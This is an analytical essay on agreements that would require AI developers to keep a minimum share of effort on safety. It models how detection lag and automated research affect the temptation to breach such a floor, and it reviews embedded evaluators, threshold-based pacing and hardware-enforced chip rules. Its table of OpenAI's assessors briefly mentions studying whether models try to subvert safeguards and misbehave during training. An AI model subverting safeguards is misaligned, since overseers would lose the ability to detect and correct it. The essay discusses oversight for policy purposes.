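A racing firm moves at speed 1 and a pacing firm moves at safety's speed, g. If one firm races in secret and its rival takes time L to notice, the racing firm gains a lead of L(1 − g). For example, if g is 0.5 and L is 0.4, the lead is 0.2. The rival can then race too, but no faster than the leader, so the lead lasts.

The firm has to compare two values. P(0) is the value of pacing forever alongside its rival, and B(L) is the value of racing against a rival that paces for a time L and then races:

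**P(0) = 1 ÷ (r − g(α − β))**

**B(L) = U + e^(β(1 − g)L) × V**

**U = ∫ e^(−(r − α + βg)t − Λ(t)) dt, taken from 0 to L**

**V = ∫ e^(−(r − α + β)t − Λ(t)) dt, taken from L onward**

r is the discount rate, α and β describe how strongly profit depends on the firm's own capability and its rival's, and Λ(t) is the danger accumulated by time t. U is the value of the profits before the rival notices. V is the value the later profits would have if both firms had raced from the start, and the factor multiplying V is the lasting benefit of the lead.

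Pacing can survive only if B(L) is no greater than P(0). Whether the lag matters depends on the hazard:

| Hazard | Lags at which pacing can survive |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | None |
| Between the two cutoffs | Up to a critical lag, L*, where B(L*) = P(0) |
| At or above (1 − g)α | All |

Detection time determines whether a firm prefers racing or pacing only when the hazard is in a middle range. Below that range, a firm prefers racing even if its rival notices immediately, and above it, a firm prefers pacing even if its rival would never notice.

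The example from the basic model has cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, a hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3. Racing is worth 14% less than pacing if the rival notices at once, and 4% more if the rival never notices. The two are equal when the rival notices after a lag, L*, of about 0.61. The model's unit of time has no fixed length, so this lag cannot be converted to months. A lag below L* makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

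The model assumes that a hidden AI model earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release. But a developer can use a hidden model for its own research, which makes a secret lead more valuable. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control may arise during internal use, often long before release. A firm that counted those risks would have more reason not to break the floor.

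### What faster research does to a fixed lag

Suppose Alder breaches a 20% floor and Birch takes three months to find out and respond. If progress is proportional to effort (λ = 1), Alder gains 0.75 months of ordinary progress when AI does not speed up research (s = 1), but three months when both developers work four times as fast (s = 4). To keep the gain at 0.75 months when s = 4, Birch would have to respond within about 23 days. With λ at 0.5, the gains are only about half as large, but Birch still has to respond four times as fast at s = 4 as at s = 1 to hold the gain constant.

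A fixed lag becomes more harmful in this way only if Alder benefits from the capability gap, because its calendar lead is about three weeks in both cases.

Agents could help Birch respond sooner. Suppose Birch used to need two months to notice a breach and another month to move its staff. If it can now redirect agents within a day, the lag falls to two months, and at s = 4 Alder gains two months of ordinary progress instead of three. That is still much more than the original 0.75 months, because faster reassignment doesn't help Birch notice the breach sooner.

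Automation may make a breach harder to notice. When a developer moves 200 researchers to new teams, many employees know about it, and any of them could tell a regulator. Far fewer people may know when the developer gives a group of AI agents new instructions.

Fudenberg and Koh's model gives more mixed results because it also includes the future profits that an open race would destroy. The table extends their formula to higher speeds, with the discount rate still at 3. These figures are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

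| Case | Maximum speed | Safety's speed | Hazard | Longest lag, L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.61 |
| Capabilities work 20% faster | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.13 |
| Capabilities and safety twice as fast, hazard 50% higher | 2 | 1 | 1.35 | 0.20 |
| Capabilities, safety and hazard all doubled | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.71 |

If AI speeds up only capabilities work, a 20% speed-up shortens the tolerable lag by almost 80%. But if safety work and danger both double along with capabilities, the tolerable lag gets slightly longer, because profits grow faster relative to the discount rate and the firms lose more by ending up in an open race. Automation therefore makes quick detection more urgent mainly if safety work falls behind, or if danger rises less than the speed of research.

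### What a released model reveals

Rivals that watch only released models will learn of each other's progress late. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it. If progress is proportional to effort, a developer that completely breaches a 20% floor for six weeks gains a calendar lead of about ten days. Six weeks is the minimum delay before rivals could have learned of the progress from the announcement, since Anthropic had to train the model first.

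Fudenberg and Koh introduce the gap between internal and released capabilities by citing METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, a pilot assessment of risks from AI agents used inside companies. METR's later study of Anthropic, which found that the pace had doubled, shows how that gap can distort the public record. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times. The post also notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed. That argument no longer worked once the internal models were included.

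The study covers one company, and Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore cannot check how much faster progress could still become. But the finding suggests that rivals who judge a competitor's pace by its releases may miss a large change.

Even a developer that knew everything about a rival's models would have only weak evidence of a breach. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, progress depends only on the speed a firm chooses, so a firm that sees its rival make unexpected progress knows that the rival has sped up. Real progress also depends on luck and good ideas. If λ is 0.5, breaching a 20% floor for four months puts Alder about two weeks ahead. Leading developers are often further apart than that for other reasons, so Birch could not tell from Alder's models whether Alder had broken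 the floor.

Reports on internal models would therefore help more with an agreement on pacing than with a safety effort floor. Policing a floor would also require developers to report how they divide their people, agents and chips. IFP recommends that companies publish information about trends and risks in automated research, and that Congress legislate on incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Neither proposal sets a share of effort for safety, but both could shorten the time before rivals learn of a breach.

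The main drawback of such reporting is that it reveals business secrets. Details about a new model could help Birch copy Alder's methods. This would reduce what Alder gains from a breach, because copying shortens its lead, but it would also reduce the reward for honest research. Also, if Birch learned that Alder was about to pull far ahead by legitimate means, it might break the floor while it could still compete. Developers could avoid much of these problems by giving the details to a regulator or an evaluator, who would tell rivals only whether each developer had kept the floor.

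### Evaluators inside the company

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten or remove the lag. In Amodei's September proposal, these evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. If a floor were one of the commitments, the evaluators could check compliance against the company's own records of staff and chips.

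Anthropic had started to carry out its part by December 2026. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, the team has six members, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. They do not receive user data, legal material or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot forbid publication, but it can ask METR to redact information in predefined categories.

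These terms could suit a floor fairly well. Anthropic says information about compute and training is too commercially sensitive to publish, and it presents evaluators' access as the alternative. METR could in principle examine how the company divides its compute and publish only whether safety received the agreed share. An evaluator would not need to know a model's architecture for this, but it might need some technical detail to judge whether a project counted as safety work.

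OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Altman pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment, and on 16 November the company published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also presents the assessments as support for its promises under the White House Accord. The table shows what each assessor will do.

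| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether OpenAI would detect it |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs by studying what happens inside models |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a possible later study of monitoring |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests |

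None of these tasks would reveal a breach of a safety effort floor, because none measures how much effort OpenAI spends on safety. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi makes the wider criticism that no assessor will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, and that this check was the main purpose of embedded evaluators.

The access is also limited in time and scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. A floor would need continuous checks because a developer can change how it divides its effort at any time. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder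 of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved.

Publication rules also affect the lag, because Birch cannot respond to what an evaluator knows about Alder until the evaluator tells someone. According to thezvi, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. That right would be valuable under a floor, because rivals would take a refusal to confirm the safety share as a warning.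 An agreement could shorten the lag further by requiring evaluators to report a suspected breach within days, separately from their longer studies.

The main objection to embedded evaluators is that they lack independence. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some AI company employees.

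Staff numbers may matter less for checking a floor than for a full safety review. Six people could not follow tens of thousands of agents, but they could check totals and examine a sample of projects. Revocable access is a more serious weakness, although an agreement could partly address it by treating withdrawal of access as a breach. Birch would then know immediately that something was wrong. Personal ties are harder to address by contract, and few people outside the industry have the expertise to replace evaluators who have such ties.

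### Which inputs to count

Once agents are plentiful, a floor that counts experiment compute as well as labor protects more safety work but also makes a breach more rewarding. In the earlier example with plentiful labor, Alder gains a month from a four-month breach of this floor, compared with about two days if the floor counts only labor. To keep the gain at two days, Birch would have to respond within nine days instead of four months. A strict floor with slow detection could therefore be less stable than a weak one.

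Developers also need some freedom to move chips, as OpenAI did under its new security rules in August 2026. An agreement could allow this by applying the floor to an average over some period. But with a quarterly average, nobody can be sure of a breach until the quarter ends. At s = 4, a complete breach of a 20% floor yields up to three months of ordinary progress by then, compared with one month under a monthly average. Shorter periods would reduce the gain but require more frequent accounting and cause more accidental violations.

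### A floor that changes with automation

The parties could also tie f to a measure of how much AI speeds up research. They might raise it to help safety work keep up, or lower it to keep the temptation constant. With proportional returns, the earlier formula for Alder's lead becomes:

**lead = L × s × f ÷ (1 − f)**

The parties would have to lower the floor from 20% to 11% at s = 2, and to 6% at s = 4, to hold the lead gained from a three-month breach at 0.75 months. The agreement might survive, but safety would get its smallest share of effort when research was fastest. Total safety effort could still rise if the developers had far more agents and chips by then.

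Raising the floor increases the gain from a breach. If the parties raise it to a third when s reaches 2, a three-month breach yields three months of ordinary progress. Birch would have to respond four times as fast to bring the gain back to 0.75 months, even though research is only twice as fast. A rising floor therefore makes sense only with much better monitoring.

Measuring the speed-up is another obstacle. Suppose the agreement sets the floor at 10% multiplied by the measured speed-up. METR's central estimate of two for Anthropic gives a floor of 20%, but its range of 1.3 to 3 gives anything from 13% to 30%. Estimates can also change quickly. According to thezvi, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and six weeks later the estimate was about 1.9. Because a higher measured speed-up would raise the floor, each developer would have a reason to understate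 its automation, and evaluators would need the same internal data that Anthropic redacted from METR's published study.

### Reallocation after a threshold

IFP proposes a conditional form of pacing. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move people and compute to other work. That work could be research on making models safer or society more resilient, but it could also be serving customers or developing new applications.

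That choice could make compliance a much smaller sacrifice than under an ordinary floor. In the original example, Alder's net gain of 5 from breaking the agreement already subtracts the 2 it loses in safety work. Suppose it could instead use the same people and chips to earn 6 from customers. Breaking the agreement would then mean giving up 6 instead of 2, so its net gain would fall to 1. If it could earn 7 from customers, the net gain would be zero.

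But a company that moved all these resources to customers would do no additional safety work. Capabilities research would slow, giving existing safety work more time, but the extra revenue could later pay for more research chips. The proposal therefore reduces the temptation partly because it requires less safety effort than a floor would.

A conditional agreement may be easier to negotiate. IFP points out that some disagreements about pacing come from different predictions about how far automation will go and how much it will speed up progress. A developer that expects no dramatic acceleration can accept a threshold it never expects to reach, and IFP's version would still allow much faster progress than today. But the restriction takes effect when a lead may already be very valuable, so if detection took as long as before, the gain from a breach would be high from the first day.

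The parties would also have to agree on whether a company had crossed the threshold. thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who reads her colleagues' study as showing that Anthropic has already crossed a line that its own safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration". Rivals negotiating a threshold would have stronger reasons to dispute the evidence than a company applying a policy it wrote for itself. IFP wants the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop guidelines for managing rapid progress, with a budget of at least $84 million a year.

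### Guarantees built into chips

Hardware could check some of these terms without relying on what companies report. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses AI chips with an added secure processor that could verify claims about what a chip has done or will do. An agreement could use such chips only for verification or have them enforce a set of rules directly.

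Their model compares how much a state would gain by being the first to defect. Cooperation is worth 1, winning the race safely is worth W, and losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If p is the first defector's chance of winning and d is the probability that an open race ends in catastrophe, the agreement is stable when:

**W × (1 − d) × p < 1**

With W at 1.5 and d at 10%, a state keeps the agreement unless it sees more than a 74% chance of winning by defecting first. If W is 2, that threshold falls to 56%. Aarne and Petrie start from a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and they raise the figure to 10% because an open race would be more dangerous than the average future. They consider a W of 1.5 reasonable for states that value what they already have, but a company that could take most of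 a market might have a much higher W.

Detection time affects the gain through p. For illustration, suppose two developers start with equal chances of winning, and each month of lead, measured in ordinary progress, adds 6 percentage points to the leader's chance. The table shows how long a complete breach of a 20% floor would have to go unnoticed for defecting to be worthwhile, assuming d is 10% and returns are proportional.

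| Value of winning, W | Highest chance of winning at which the agreement holds | Longest lag at s = 1 | Longest lag at s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 89% | 26 months | 6.5 months |
| 1.5 | 74% | 16 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 56% | 3.7 months | 0.9 months |

If winning would double a developer's value, quarterly checks would be just about enough at the old pace of research but far too slow at four times that pace. The danger of a race can offset the faster pace, since with W at 2, a 33% chance of catastrophe would bring the limit on p back up to about 75%.

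Aarne and Petrie expect verification alone to keep p close to 50%, because rivals could detect a defection quickly and respond at once. But verification alone leaves all the chips able to do forbidden work. If the agreement collapsed, every party could immediately switch large amounts of compute to that work, and the resulting race could be sudden and dangerous. Knowing this might also make the parties more reluctant to defect.

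Rules enforced by the chips would prevent most breaches. But if one party found a way around the rules, its rivals' chips would still enforce them, so p could be higher than with verification alone. Suppose Birch detects Alder's breach after one month at s = 4. If Birch can respond immediately, Alder leads by one month of ordinary progress and has a 56% chance of winning. If Birch needs three more months to change the rules on its own chips, Alder's lead grows to four months and its chance to 74%. Hardware enforcement would therefore need a quick way to release the other parties from the rules once they had proof of a breach.

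Allowing the rules to change can give one party leverage over the others. Aarne and Petrie consider chips that stop working unless their owners regularly install approved updates. The updates would let the parties adjust a floor as automation advanced, but a party whose approval was necessary could threaten to withhold it and let everyone's chips stop working. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting some of the parties extend the existing rules when the whole group cannot agree on new ones.

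Chips might be used to prove that a developer reserved 20% of its research compute for a particular team, but someone would still have to inspect the team's projects to decide whether they count as safety work. In the model, the parties are states, a race can only be won or lost, and each party either complies or defects completely. So the model is more useful for comparing types of agreement than for predicting whether companies would keep a floor.

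The system would take time and international cooperation to build. Inspectors would have to oversee chip factories, track chips after production and account for large stocks of older chips without the secure processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the added cost might rise from about 5% to 10% if two rival blocs each supplied their own security components. IFP recommends test facilities, prize competitions and a first fully verifiable data center, which suggests that developers could not rely on such hardware for an agreement made in the next few months.
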